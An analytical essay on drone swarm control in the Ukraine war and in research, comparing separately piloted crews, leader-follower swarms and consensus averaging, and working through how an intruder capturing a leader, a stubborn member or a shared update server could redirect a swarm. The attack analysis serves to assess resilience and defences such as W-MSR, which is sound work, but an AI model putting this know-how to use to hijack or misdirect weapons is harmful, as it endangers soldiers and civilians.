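Delta may have more direct control at sea. Ukraine tested Delta's ability to control uncrewed systems at REPMUS 2026, an international naval exercise, according to KP.UA's *Україна представила можливості бойової системи DELTA на навчаннях НАТО* (2026). The report's Ukrainian word for "control", *upravlinnia*, can also mean "management", so it is unclear whether Delta steered the vehicles, assigned them tasks or helped officers keep track of them.

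Mission Control also lets officials influence crews without giving orders. It supplies data to a scheme that awards drone units points for verified kills, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*. If officials doubled the points for destroying a jammer, crews all along the front would have more reason to look for jammers. The shift would be gradual, and each crew could ignore the incentive.

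An intruder in Delta could mislead pilots but could not fly their drones. A false report of a gun in a wood might waste several crews' time. Marking a Ukrainian trench as Russian would be more dangerous, because soldiers on both sides look much the same through a thermal camera at night. Several crews might then attack their own side, each believing it had chosen the target properly.

Separate copies of Delta could limit how far such an intruder reached. In November 2026, Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country to use the system. Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026), so an intruder in the German copy should not find Ukraine's targets there. But the two countries plan to develop Delta together, and a malicious change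 to shared code could reach both copies.

### Spiderweb's 117 drones

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bomber bases with 117 FPV drones in an operation called Spiderweb. The bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, so the planners had first positioned the drones deep inside Russia. Preparation took 18 months, according to *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins* (Veselov, 2026).

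President Volodymyr Zelensky said afterwards that the number of operators had matched the number of drones. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes with the help of AI. These aids guided each drone separately. Veselov argues that the drones did not act as a collective, and that target selection, logistics, deception and timing decided the outcome.

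Spiderweb shows that a mass attack does not need a single controller directing the drones in flight. The planners had chosen the bases, the launch points and the time, so each pilot could attack without consulting the others. If one link had failed, Ukraine would have lost one drone. To redirect the whole attack after launch, an intruder would have had to take over the drones one by one or exploit something that all the links had in common.

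The planning was much more centralized. Before launch, someone with authority over the plan could have picked different bases for all 117 drones to attack. The pilots would probably have noticed an unexplained change, since they could see where they were flying.

In Russia's attacks, hundreds of long-range Shahed drones may fly at once, mixed with decoys, but Veselov writes that they generally follow assigned routes. There is no public evidence that hundreds of them divide targets among themselves or reorganize after losses. In this respect, a Shahed attack resembles a drone show. Anyone who could alter the stored routes could redirect the whole salvo, and no pilot would be watching through a camera to notice.

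### Three drones and a trench

The best-documented software swarms in the war use a program from Swarmer, a Nasdaq-listed company. Many of the details come from one September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that other outlets quoted or summarized.

A typical attack on a trench uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. According to the Journal's text in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and tells them to attack when they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide among themselves which will drop the bombs and when. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes the bombers as large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.

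The drones thus divide the last stage of the task among themselves, while the operator chooses the area and permits the attack. It is less clear whether a person checks the specific target. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the operator tells the drones to attack once they have located the target. This could mean that the operator gives the order in advance, or that the operator waits until the reconnaissance drone has found something and looks at the picture first.

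Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the stricter version, in which software works out which drone is best placed to continue, and the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. They say they develop such systems, and they argue that NATO should adopt them. Their article is good evidence of how the industry presents its products, but it does not show that every crew in combat checks every target.

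If the operator has approved an attack in advance, an intruder may be able to capture the swarm just by moving its search zone. If the operator has to confirm each target, the intruder must also obtain or fake that confirmation.

Swarmer's software reduces the number of people a mission needs, though by less than the largest demonstrations suggest. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a mission takes a planner, a navigator and an operator instead of nine people. If that comparison refers to the usual three drones, the software cuts the crew from three people per drone to one. A larger swarm with the same crew would need even fewer people per drone.

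### Counting Swarmer's missions

An officer told the Journal that one unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the company had tested it with 25. A year later, in August 2026, Veselov still cited the same figures and concluded that combat deployments remained tactical.

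The company's count of missions is far higher than the officer's. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Swarmer (2026) says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, an earlier report by Straight Arrow News, gives more than 10,000. Use may have grown tenfold, or the two figures may cover different things.

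"Supported" could include flights by a single drone that used Swarmer's software to navigate. A rough calculation suggests that the term covers more than group attacks like the one on the trench. If a typical unit flew 100 swarm missions a year, it would take almost 400 units flying since April 2024 to reach 100,000. That is possible, but the public evidence for group attacks is limited to a few accounts, and the total comes from Swarmer, which has a financial interest in attracting investors.

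Even if all 100,000 missions involved swarms, they would be a small part of the war. Ukrainian troops entered about that many mission results in Delta every two days in September 2026.

### One interface for a group of cargo drones

A newer system is more centralized. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes software that lets one operator send a group of drones to the front with supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes.

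Staggering the drones' arrivals lets one person handle several. Suppose each flight takes 15 minutes and needs manual control for the last three. One operator can manage five drones if they arrive three minutes apart, since the fan-out formula gives (12 + 3) / 3 = 5. If all five arrived together, four would have to wait.

According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion among the first to use the system regularly, doubled their deliveries within a month. The ministry does not give the number of deliveries or drones, so more aircraft or better weather may explain some of the increase.

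It also overstates the drones' resistance to electronic warfare by describing them as invulnerable to it. Flying without GPS protects a drone from satellite jamming, but the ministry says the drones also rely on secure communications, which an enemy can try to jam.

This is control from a ground station, although the drones fly most of the route by themselves. An intruder with access to the interface could mark a different area and send the whole group there.

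| Arrangement | Who or what steers | Who chooses the target or destination | What an intruder would have to control to redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV crews | One pilot per drone | The crew, within its assigned area | Each link, or the information that the pilots trust |
| Spiderweb | One pilot per drone, with some onboard help | The planners | The plan before launch, or each link afterwards |
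| Swarmer attack | The drones | The operator sets the zone; accounts differ on the exact target | The operator's interface, and possibly a confirmation |
| Cargo group | The drones, then the operator | The operator | The operator's interface |

### Why swarms at the front are small

Russian jamming is one likely reason the swarms are small. Drones that divide up a task have to exchange messages, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of drones. Three drones form three pairs, eight form 28 and 25 form 300. RISE's radios interfered with one another even without jamming. At the front, jamming might split a large swarm into groups that could not agree on which drones should attack.

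Most targets also don't justify a large swarm. Two of the bombers in Swarmer's attack can drop 50 small bombs between them. Sending 20 bombers to the same trench would put a larger number of expensive aircraft at risk for little extra effect.

Conditions on the ground also limit the size of a group. RISE's field crew could set out vehicles in the open at Fort Campbell, but a Ukrainian crew that laid out 100 drones within reach of Russian drones would risk losing them before take-off. Trees and buildings block the radio links between low-flying drones, much as they blocked CCAST's links.

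Commanders have reason to limit their trust in the software too. Fink and Westlake warn that once drones enter contested airspace and communications start to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad information. A wrong position on the map could lead three drones to attack the wrong trench, but 100 drones sharing that error could do far more damage before anyone noticed. Starting with three also lets a crew learn how the software behaves without risking many aircraft or a whole operation.

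Demonstrations avoid most of these problems because the organizers choose the site, the weather and the targets. Veselov says that the architecture of Ukraine's swarms may be able to handle more drones, but that the swarms cannot yet do so on the battlefield.

### Redirecting many units

An intruder who wanted to turn 100 separately piloted drones against a new target would have to take over 100 links or deceive 100 pilots. If an orchestrator controlled the drones, one stolen login might be enough. Separate crews may also use different frequencies, and drones from different makers may have to be hijacked in different ways. Pilots who lost control of their drones could warn the others by phone.

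This protection is weaker if the crews depend on the same equipment. Starlink outages disrupted many Ukrainian units at once, and Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (November 2026) described an attack through a shared supplier.

The German company Quantum Systems makes Vector reconnaissance drones for Ukraine and the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Hackers broke into its networks and placed malicious code on its update server, disguised as a new version of Qbase, the program customers use to plan the drones' flights. The fake update spread to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers. It was found there during an inspection, before it reached any drones.

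Militarnyi, which draws on Der Spiegel, does not report what the code was meant to do. It might have stolen flight plans or stopped the program from working. If it could alter routes, crews in separate units and even separate countries might have loaded the false routes themselves. Each drone would still have had its own pilot and radio link, but these would have helped only if someone had noticed it flying the wrong way.

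The company said that it had contained the threat and that operators had faced no risk. The hackers had not captured any aircraft, but the discovery of their code led the Bundeswehr to ground all its drones from the manufacturer for a time.

Using several suppliers would limit the damage, as with the Navy's boats. Units can also test an update on a few drones before installing it on the rest, but a crew losing drones to a new Russian jammer will want the fix that day.

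### The price of dispersion

Independent crews often duplicate each other's work. Two crews may chase the same truck while a second truck drives past unwatched. Delta's map should reduce this, but only if crews are quick enough to enter what they are doing. The points scheme may make the duplication worse, because a unit that spots a valuable target has a reason to attack it before a neighbour does.

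Crews also interfere with one another. Two pilots on the same frequency can disrupt each other's video, and a jammer that protects one trench from Russian drones can bring down a Ukrainian drone passing overhead. A central planner could assign frequencies and tell the jammer's crew when to switch it off. Separate units have to arrange this among themselves, often with different equipment and habits. Fink and Westlake write that even the threshold for how reliable information must be to support a mission often varies by unit, system or type of mission.

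Recalling every drone is harder still. Suppose a headquarters learns that a column of Russian trucks is carrying prisoners to an exchange. The order to leave the trucks alone goes from the headquarters to the brigade, then to the battalion, then to the crews. If each step takes five minutes, the crews hear it after 15, and by then a drone already in the air may have struck. A warning on Delta's map would reach the crews faster, but a pilot watching the video might miss it, and the headquarters would still have to find out which crews had seen it.

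An intruder who wanted the crews to attack the trucks would have to send a forged order down the same chain of command, and any officer or pilot along the way could question it.

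## Leader-follower swarms: steering the group through one aircraft

In a leader-follower swarm, most vehicles steer by one or a few others. Capturing the leader might therefore be enough to redirect the whole group, whereas capturing one of Ukraine's separately piloted drones would not redirect the others. Designers accept the risk because the followers can be very simple. In some designs, a follower has no map, destination or link to the ground, and only measures its neighbours' positions and speeds.

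### The basic rule

Suppose the drones have to agree on a heading. Each follower keeps turning towards its neighbours' headings, and those that receive the leader's heading also turn towards that. Tu and Rasouli (2026), in *Chaotically Paced Transit of an Embedded-Leader Swarm with Local Spring-Damper Formation Control*, give a standard version of this rule for positions. Adapted to headings, it is:

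rate of turn = sum over neighbours of a × (neighbour's heading − own heading) + k × b × (leader's heading − own heading)

Here a sets how strongly a follower responds to each neighbour, and k sets how strongly it responds to the leader. The number b is 1 for followers that receive the leader's heading and 0 for the others.

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, studied a version in which, at each step, every follower changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings, while the leader's heading stays fixed. Suppose three followers are flying north (0 degrees) in a line behind a leader that has just turned east (90 degrees), and each follower averages its heading with that of the drone ahead.

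| Step | Leader | First follower | Second follower | Third follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 78.75 | 45 | 11.25 |

The leader's turn passes down the line one drone at a time, so the third follower doesn't start turning until the third step. The first follower comes within one degree of the leader's heading after seven steps and the third after 14.

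The followers never catch up with a leader that keeps turning. If the leader turns by 10 degrees at every step, the first follower ends up 20 degrees behind it, the second 40 and the third 60. Tu and Rasouli describe the same lag in position, and solve it for some drones by also sending them the speed at which the route advances.

Every drone ends up on the leader's heading if a chain of communication runs from the leader to each of them. *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (2022) states this condition for a more general model. If the link between the first and second followers broke after step 3, the second would stay at 45 degrees and the third would gradually turn to that heading too.

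The chain can be incomplete at times. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that the followers still converge on the leader's heading when drones move in and out of range, as long as the changing links connect everyone to the leader often enough.

The rule doesn't check whether the leader's heading makes sense. The leader steers the group because it never updates its own value, so any other member that does the same also acts as a leader, even though nobody chose it for that role.

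### How few drones can steer a group

Followers don't need to know which member is leading. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated animals that turned away from neighbours that were too close, and otherwise moved towards nearby ones and matched their direction. A few "informed" animals also had a preferred direction, which they balanced against staying with the group. The others did not know which animals were informed, or whether any were.

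Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to guide them accurately. The share fell from about 50% in a group of 10 (about five animals) to less than 5% in a group of 200 (fewer than ten), according to Princeton University's *Flocking together* (2005). Couzin and colleagues also cite evidence that about 5% of a swarm of real honeybees can guide the rest to a new nest.

When the five informed animals in a group of 50 gave more weight to their preferred direction, the group became more accurate but also more likely to split. An intruder with only a few captured drones might therefore have to turn them gradually to bring the others along.

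The researchers then gave some informed animals a different preferred direction from the rest. When the two camps were equal in size, the group went between the two directions if they were close and chose one at random if they were far apart. In a group of 100 with six informed animals in one camp and five in the other, the group followed the six, provided the directions differed enough.

In a drone swarm that worked like this model, an intruder might be able to redirect the group without capturing any of the original leaders. If five of 100 drones knew the real route, six captured followers given a new destination could have more influence on the swarm's direction.

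The model may not transfer directly to drones. Jon Kerridge, who studies how pedestrians move, cautioned in Khamsi's *Minority rule works for animals* (2005) that it might not apply to people, because they can communicate. Drones usually can too, so the five that had the route could warn the others by radio. The followers would then need a way to decide which group's messages to rely on.

### Losing a leader and losing control of one

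If the leader in the line of four crashed after step 3, the first follower would have no drone ahead of it and would hold its heading of 78.75 degrees. The other two would gradually match that heading, so the first follower would be leading the group without having the route. All three would end up flying about 11 degrees off course and would be about 2 kilometres to one side after 10 kilometres.

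If an intruder captured the leader instead, the followers would keep receiving its heading as usual. The intruder could turn the leader south, and the others would follow.

In many leader-follower swarms, a ground station sends the leader its route during flight, and an enemy can jam or intercept that link. Tu and Rasouli's design doesn't need the link because the leader stores the starting point and destination before take-off and generates the route itself. They simulated 30 drones in three clusters of ten, each with its own leader. Only one leader had the full route, and it broadcast a single number, the speed of progress along the route, to the other two. The 27 followers received no messages and steered by measuring the positions and speeds of nearby drones.

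Leader 1 also varied the speed irregularly between 1 and 3 metres per second to make the swarm harder to predict. In ten simulated flights of 130 metres, a 20-second forecast that assumed constant speed was typically wrong by 7.6 metres. The error was 0.37 metres for a swarm that did fly at constant speed. Varying the speed also made the followers hold formation less accurately. Their largest errors in transit averaged 10.2 centimetres, compared with 4.5 at constant speed.

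The irregular speed conceals when the swarm will arrive, but its straight path still reveals where it is going. An observer who knew the formula behind the speed changes might predict them much better, though the researchers did not test this.

The paper calls leader 1 "a single point of failure" but does not analyze its loss or any break in the links between leaders. Whoever loads the destination before take-off decides where all 30 drones go. The swarm has no link through which an intruder could send it a new route, but this also means the operator would need another channel to retask or recall it.

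Tu and Rasouli's equations show roughly what an intruder could achieve by capturing a leader, though they did not simulate a capture. The three leaders keep their positions relative to one another in a chain, with leader 2 in the middle. If an intruder held leader 1 at 30 metres to one side of its proper place, the other two leaders and their clusters would also end up 30 metres out. If the intruder held leader 3 there instead, leader 2 would end up 20 metres out and leader 1 only 10, because leader 1 would still be steering back towards its stored route. These distances would grow in proportion if leader 3 moved further away, because the rule does not limit how far one leader can drag another.

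### Electing and rotating leaders

If the drones elect a new leader after losing the old one, the new leader needs to know the route, so the designers have to store copies of it on several drones. An enemy who recovered any of those drones after a crash might learn the destination.

If a swarm elects a new leader only when the current leader's regular signal stops, a captured leader can stay in place by continuing to send that signal. Some election rules would also be easy to exploit. If the highest drone becomes leader, a captured follower could take over by climbing above the rest or reporting a false altitude.

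Another approach is to change leaders before an attack succeeds. In *From Static to Adaptive Defense*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated five drones patrolling a circle with a radius of 300 metres. One drone at a time received orders from a ground station and passed them to the others. The attacker tried to cut the swarm off from its orders by flooding a drone with requests or jamming a link. Each attack lasted 15 seconds, after which the attacker needed five more seconds to choose the next target.

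The drones could give the leader's role to another drone in one second, without changing places. They could also send messages around a blocked link or move the whole network to another radio frequency. Over 2,000 practice runs, software on each drone learned when to use these three defences.

The hardest opponent always attacked the current leader or the most important link. The new method kept an average of 99.96% of the drones connected when the leader was attacked, though one of four earlier methods kept all of them connected. Against attacks on links, the new method kept 93.67% connected, compared with 79.1% for the best of the earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues report results for the three defences together, so the figures do not show how much switching leaders contributed.

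The study covers disabling drones rather than capturing them. It assumes that the ground station is trustworthy and that the attacker can only overload drones and jam links. It uses only five drones, and its attackers do not learn from the defence.

Rotation could even help an intruder who had already captured a follower. A fixed leader would never take orders from that follower, but in a rotating system the intruder could wait for the captured drone's turn to lead. If five drones led for ten minutes each, the captured one would lead for ten minutes in every 50. An intruder who could also trigger the switch might not have to wait.

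An attacker could also exploit the training method. A central computer, which could be the ground station, combined what the drones had learned and gave more weight to those with better results. A captured drone that exaggerated its results during training could have had more influence on the software of all the others.

### Hiding the leader

An observer may be able to pick out a leader from its movements. In the line of four, the leader turned first and the followers turned one after another, so anyone watching could work out which drone to attack.

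*An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams* (2019) describes a way to hide a flock's leader, the only robot that has the route, by training two programs against each other. One adjusts how the flock flies, while the other observes the flock and tries to identify the leader. Ideally, the flock ends up flying well with a leader that is hard to identify.

*Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a leader robot trained by trial and error to move like its followers while still guiding them. This worked better than an earlier method that only tuned the settings of a conventional leader-follower program. Human observers were also less accurate at picking out the leader when the robots used the new method.

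Disguising the leader's movements would not help if an enemy could identify it by its radio. If only one drone exchanged messages with the ground station, for example, an enemy could look for that drone's transmissions. The disguise also would not help against an intruder inside the ground station, where the crew would probably know which drone was leading. If an intruder had already taken control of the leader, the followers would still go wherever it led, and its ordinary-looking movements might make it harder to identify as the compromised drone.

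### Using several leaders

A swarm can also have several leaders at once. If the leaders hold fixed positions, the followers end up within the area the leaders enclose. For example, with three leaders at the corners of a triangle, the followers would end up inside the triangle or on its edge. According to *Topological Clusters in Multi-Agent Networks* (2023), this happens if and only if every follower has a chain of communication from at least one leader.

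An intruder who captured one leader could move one corner of the triangle, and the effect on each follower would depend on which leaders' signals it could receive. If three leaders are flying on a heading of 90 degrees and an intruder turns one of them to 0, a follower that gives all three equal weight and has no other neighbours will settle at 60 degrees. A follower that receives signals only from the captured leader will turn to 0, and the swarm may split.

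Extra leaders therefore protect the group best when each follower takes input from several of them. But averaging those inputs only weakens a captured leader's influence, unless the followers use a rule that requires several leaders to agree.

### Relaying orders in Oklahoma

A leader can be a drone that issues orders or one that only relays them. Leader 1 in Tu and Rasouli's swarm generates the route that the other drones follow, while the leader in Zhou and colleagues' swarm relays commands from the ground station. As with a satellite link, authenticating the commands would stop a captured relay from forging new ones, but not from blocking or delaying them.

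The large relay drone in Shield AI's 2026 Oklahoma test, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, may have done both. According to MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026), a mesh network linked it to several Hornets, faster drones made by the European company Destinus.

Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes the V-BAT as a relay, not a reconnaissance aircraft. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*, a promotional case study that appears to cover the same event, describes it as both. In the company's version, a Hornet received target updates from the V-BAT and planned a low route to the new location without anyone editing its waypoints. The company's Hivemind software also timed the Hornets' flights so they could approach targets from several directions.

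"Target updates from V-BAT" could mean that an operator chose the new location and the V-BAT relayed it. In that case, authentication could stop a captured V-BAT from substituting a different location. The phrase could also mean that the V-BAT worked out the location from its own sensors. An intruder who controlled the V-BAT could then send the Hornets somewhere else, if they accepted its message as genuine. Either way, the V-BAT was not a leader in the sense of the averaging rule, because the Hornets planned their own routes instead of copying its movements.

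Shield AI says that operators defined the targets and kept the decision to engage. As with an orchestrator, this would restrain an intruder only if the operators' approval and the images used to make that decision did not depend on the captured V-BAT. In a later exercise in Segovia, Spain, a Hornet made its final attack manoeuvre on an operator's command, according to a Shield AI press release (2026). The company plans to move the software to Destinus's Ruta strike aircraft in Ukraine and have V-BATs work with several of them.

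These accounts all come from Shield AI or from outlets repeating its announcements. The case study omits the number of Hornets and what they would do if an enemy shot down the V-BAT. It is fair evidence that a Hornet could change its route after an update in flight. The evidence that the network is resilient is much weaker, since none of the accounts describes an attempt to jam the V-BAT or take it over.

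Shield AI says it has installed its Hivemind software on more than 30 types of aircraft. In November 2026 the software flew the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to accompany crewed fighters, in formation for the first time, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. An attacker who could alter the software on every aircraft in a formation would not need to identify the leader.

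## Consensus control: agreement by averaging and by auction

In a leader-follower swarm, a few drones have a special role, which an intruder can take over by capturing one of them. Consensus control removes that role. Drones can agree on a value, such as a heading, an altitude or a meeting point, by averaging their own values with those of their neighbours, the drones they can reach by radio. They can divide up tasks by auction.

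Scharre argued that an enemy might hijack parts of a swarm with no central controller, but not all of it. Averaging allows a direct test of this claim, because anyone can calculate how far one captured drone would move the others.

### Averaging a heading

In the standard averaging rule, each drone repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

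new value = w₀ × own value + sum over neighbours of w × neighbour's value

The weights w₀ and w add up to 1. If they are all equal, the result is an ordinary average. Leader-follower swarms use the same rule, but with a leader.

Suppose three drones, all in radio contact, are flying on headings of 0, 10 and 20 degrees. Each calculates the average, 10, and turns to it, so they agree after one step. If a fourth drone joins on a heading of 90, reports it honestly and follows the same rule, all four settle on 30 degrees, which is 20 degrees away from the heading the first three had agreed on.

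### One drone that never updates

Suppose an intruder has captured the fourth drone, which keeps broadcasting 90 and never updates. The three honest drones again average 0, 10, 20 and 90 and turn to 30. At the next step they average 30, 30, 30 and 90 and turn to 45, and then to 56.25. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and after 16 steps the honest drones are within one degree of 90.

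Like the leader of a leader-follower swarm, the stubborn drone steers the group by never updating its own value. The intruder does this without breaking into a ground station, winning an election among the drones or sending anything that resembles an order. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, confirm that this works for any value the intruder picks. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, add that a malfunctioning robot can have the same effect. For example, a drone whose compass had jammed at 90 degrees would lead the others east as reliably as a captured one.

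A larger swarm would also follow, but more slowly. With 99 honest drones and one stubborn one, all in contact, the gap closes by 1% at each step. If the drones updated ten times a second and could turn quickly enough, the honest ones would be halfway to the stubborn drone's heading in about seven seconds and within a degree of it in about 44. The average heading would change by less than a degree at each step, so a program that checked only for sudden turns would not detect this.

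Authenticating messages would not help either. A captured drone still holds its keys, so its neighbours would accept its broadcasts as genuine.

Scharre's claim is therefore wrong for a swarm that relies on plain averaging, because one ordinary member can redirect every drone linked to it, directly or through other drones. The effect depends on what the drones average. An intruder can choose where the swarm goes if the drones average their heading or the centre of a search. If they average only the spacing between them, the intruder can bunch them up or spread them out but can't choose their destination.

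A captured drone could also send different values to different neighbours. Researchers call a member Byzantine if it may do this or misbehave in any other way. If the fourth drone told one neighbour that its heading was 0 degrees and told the other two that it was 90, the first would settle at 45 degrees and the others at 67.5, so the group would gradually separate. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, point out that a drone can do this when it sends each neighbour a separate message, but not on a broadcast channel, where every drone in range receives the same message. Researchers call a member malicious if it breaks the rule but sends everyone the same value, as a stubborn drone does.

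### Discarding the extremes

The best-known defence is Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced consensus (W-MSR), in which each drone discards its neighbours' most extreme values before averaging. The designers first choose a number F, the most captured members they expect the swarm to have to withstand. As Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, describe it, each drone then repeats three steps:

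1. It sorts the values it has received, together with its own.
2. It discards the F highest values among those above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer. It does the same with the lowest values among those below its own.
3. It averages what is left, always including its own value.

With the same four drones and F set to 1, the drone at 0 receives 10, 20 and 90. It discards 90 and has no values below its own to discard, so it averages 0, 10 and 20 and turns to 10. The drone at 10 receives 0, 20 and 90, discards 0 and 90, and averages 10 and 20 to get 15. The drone at 20 also discards 0 and 90 and gets 15.

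| Step | Honest headings with plain averaging | Honest headings with W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 20 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30 | 10, 15, 15 |
| 2 | 45, 45, 45 | 13.3, 15, 15 |
| 3 | 56.25, 56.25, 56.25 | 14.4, 15, 15 |
| In the long run | 90 | 15 |

The honest drones' values always stay within the range in which they started, here 0 to 20 degrees. If a drone has at most F captured neighbours, any false value above the highest honest value must be among the F highest it receives, so the drone discards it. It discards any false value below the lowest honest value for the same reason. The remaining values all lie within the honest range, so their average does too.

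The intruder can still influence the result inside that range. Without the captured drone, the other three would have settled at 10 degrees, not 15. The intruder could pull them slightly further, to about 16, by having the captured drone match the highest honest heading at every step instead of sending more extreme values. The protection is strongest when the honest drones already roughly agree. If they started on headings from 0 to 80, the intruder could shift the result much further.

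Under W-MSR, the honest drones discard the captured drone's value at every step without identifying the drone or recording that it has misbehaved. They also discard honest values. Other methods try to find and expel bad members, but Liao and colleagues note that this requires each drone to process far more information.

### How many links the defence needs

Plain averaging works whenever a chain of links connects every pair of drones. W-MSR needs many more links because each drone discards some of the values it receives and must have enough left to learn what the rest of the swarm is doing.

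Suppose six drones form two groups of three. Each drone is linked to the other two in its group and to one partner in the opposite group. One group is flying on a heading of 0 degrees and the other on a heading of 90. With plain averaging, all six would settle at 45. With W-MSR and F set to 1, each drone discards its partner's value because it is the only one that differs from its own. The groups therefore never agree, even though none of the drones has been captured.

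Researchers measure a network's resistance to such splits by its r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty sets of drones S₁ and S₂ that share no drones, at least one set contains a drone with r or more neighbours outside that set. If S is that set, i is the drone and Nᵢ is the set of its neighbours, then |Nᵢ \ S| ≥ r. The two groups of three fail this test for r = 2, because each drone has only one neighbour in the other group.

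A stricter measure, (r, s)-robustness, also counts how many drones have those outside links. Let X(S) be the set of drones in S that have at least r neighbours outside S. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for every such pair of sets, at least one of these conditions holds:

- |X(S₁)| = |S₁|, so every drone in S₁ has enough outside neighbours
- |X(S₂)| = |S₂|, so every drone in S₂ does
- |X(S₁)| + |X(S₂)| ≥ s, so at least s drones in the two groups do

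If the swarm contains at most F malicious drones in total, the honest drones are certain to agree under W-MSR if and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust. The reason is easiest to see when the third condition holds, because at least F+1 drones then have F+1 outside neighbours each. At most F of these drones can be malicious, so at least one is honest, and it cannot discard all F+1 outside values if they lie on the same side of its own. The four fully connected drones are robust enough for F = 1.

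(2F+1)-robustness is enough if members may be Byzantine, or if there may be more captured drones but no drone has more than F of them as neighbours. Even if F of a drone's 2F+1 outside neighbours are captured and it discards the values of F others, it still keeps one value from an uncaptured outside neighbour.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Four drones cannot be 3-robust, but they can withstand some Byzantine behaviour. For example, the captured drone might send −90 to the drone at 0, 10 to the drone at 10 and 90 to the drone at 20. The honest drones would move to 5, 10 and 15, then to 7.5, 10 and 12.5, and eventually agree on 10.

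Several researchers have tried to find the fewest links that would do. Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, proved that any r-robust network needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links, however many members it has. The smallest network that can be r-robust has 2r − 1 members, which gives these minimums:

| Captured neighbours each drone can withstand (F) | Smallest swarm | Links for plain averaging | Links for W-MSR | Links if every pair is connected |
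|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 63 | 78 |
| 7 | 29 | 28 | 315 | 406 |

Lee and Panagou (2025) extended the result to the stricter measure in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*. A swarm of 30 drones needs 323 links for each drone to withstand seven captured neighbours, or 428 for the swarm to withstand 14 malicious members in total. Connecting every pair would take 435, so a swarm designed for the greatest protection against malicious members saves only seven links.

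Their designs also have no spare links. Lee and Panagou simulated networks of nine and ten members, each with two Byzantine members that sent 100 to some neighbours and −100 to others. The honest members reached agreement, but failed to do so when the researchers removed a single link. Real drones often lose links when they move behind buildings or an enemy jams them, so a practical swarm would need more links than the minimum.

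A larger swarm can leave many pairs of drones unconnected if it accepts less than the maximum protection. In one ring-like design that Usevitch and Panagou studied, each member receives values from the k members before it in a fixed order. The network's robustness is then at least k/2, rounded up, whatever its size. To withstand three captured neighbours, each drone would have to receive values from 13 others, whether the swarm had 30 members or 1,000.

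On a broadcast channel, one transmission can serve all these links, so the main difficulty may be keeping each drone within range of enough others, rather than sending extra messages. This is a problem for a swarm that has to spread out over a valley.

The network also changes as the drones move, and nobody knows an efficient way to check how robust an arbitrary network is. Saulnier and colleagues avoid the check by choosing links that guarantee robustness. They divide the ground so that each robot has the area closest to it, and connect robots whose areas share a border. They proved that this network can always withstand one malicious robot. If each robot also connects to its neighbours' neighbours, the network can withstand two.

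In their simulations, adding links without raising F made the group easier to mislead. They placed two malicious robots among 100 and set F to 1, which was too low. With links only between bordering areas, the honest robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them had both malicious robots as neighbours. With the extra links, more honest robots received both false values but could discard only one, and the group moved towards a malicious robot's value.

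Relaying messages can make up for missing links. In Yuan and Ishii's *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), drones also use values from members several links away. A captured relay could falsify many of these values at once, so each drone checks which members handled each message and discards the extreme values that F captured members could have produced together. Each drone needs to know the layout of the network around it, and relaying adds delay.

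### When the new order is the outlier

A rule that makes drones ignore a single stubborn drone also makes them ignore a single drone that has a lawful new order. Suppose all four drones are honest and have settled on a heading of 15 degrees, and the operator sends one of them a new heading of 90. The other three each receive one value above their own and discard it, so they stay at 15 while the fourth turns to 90.

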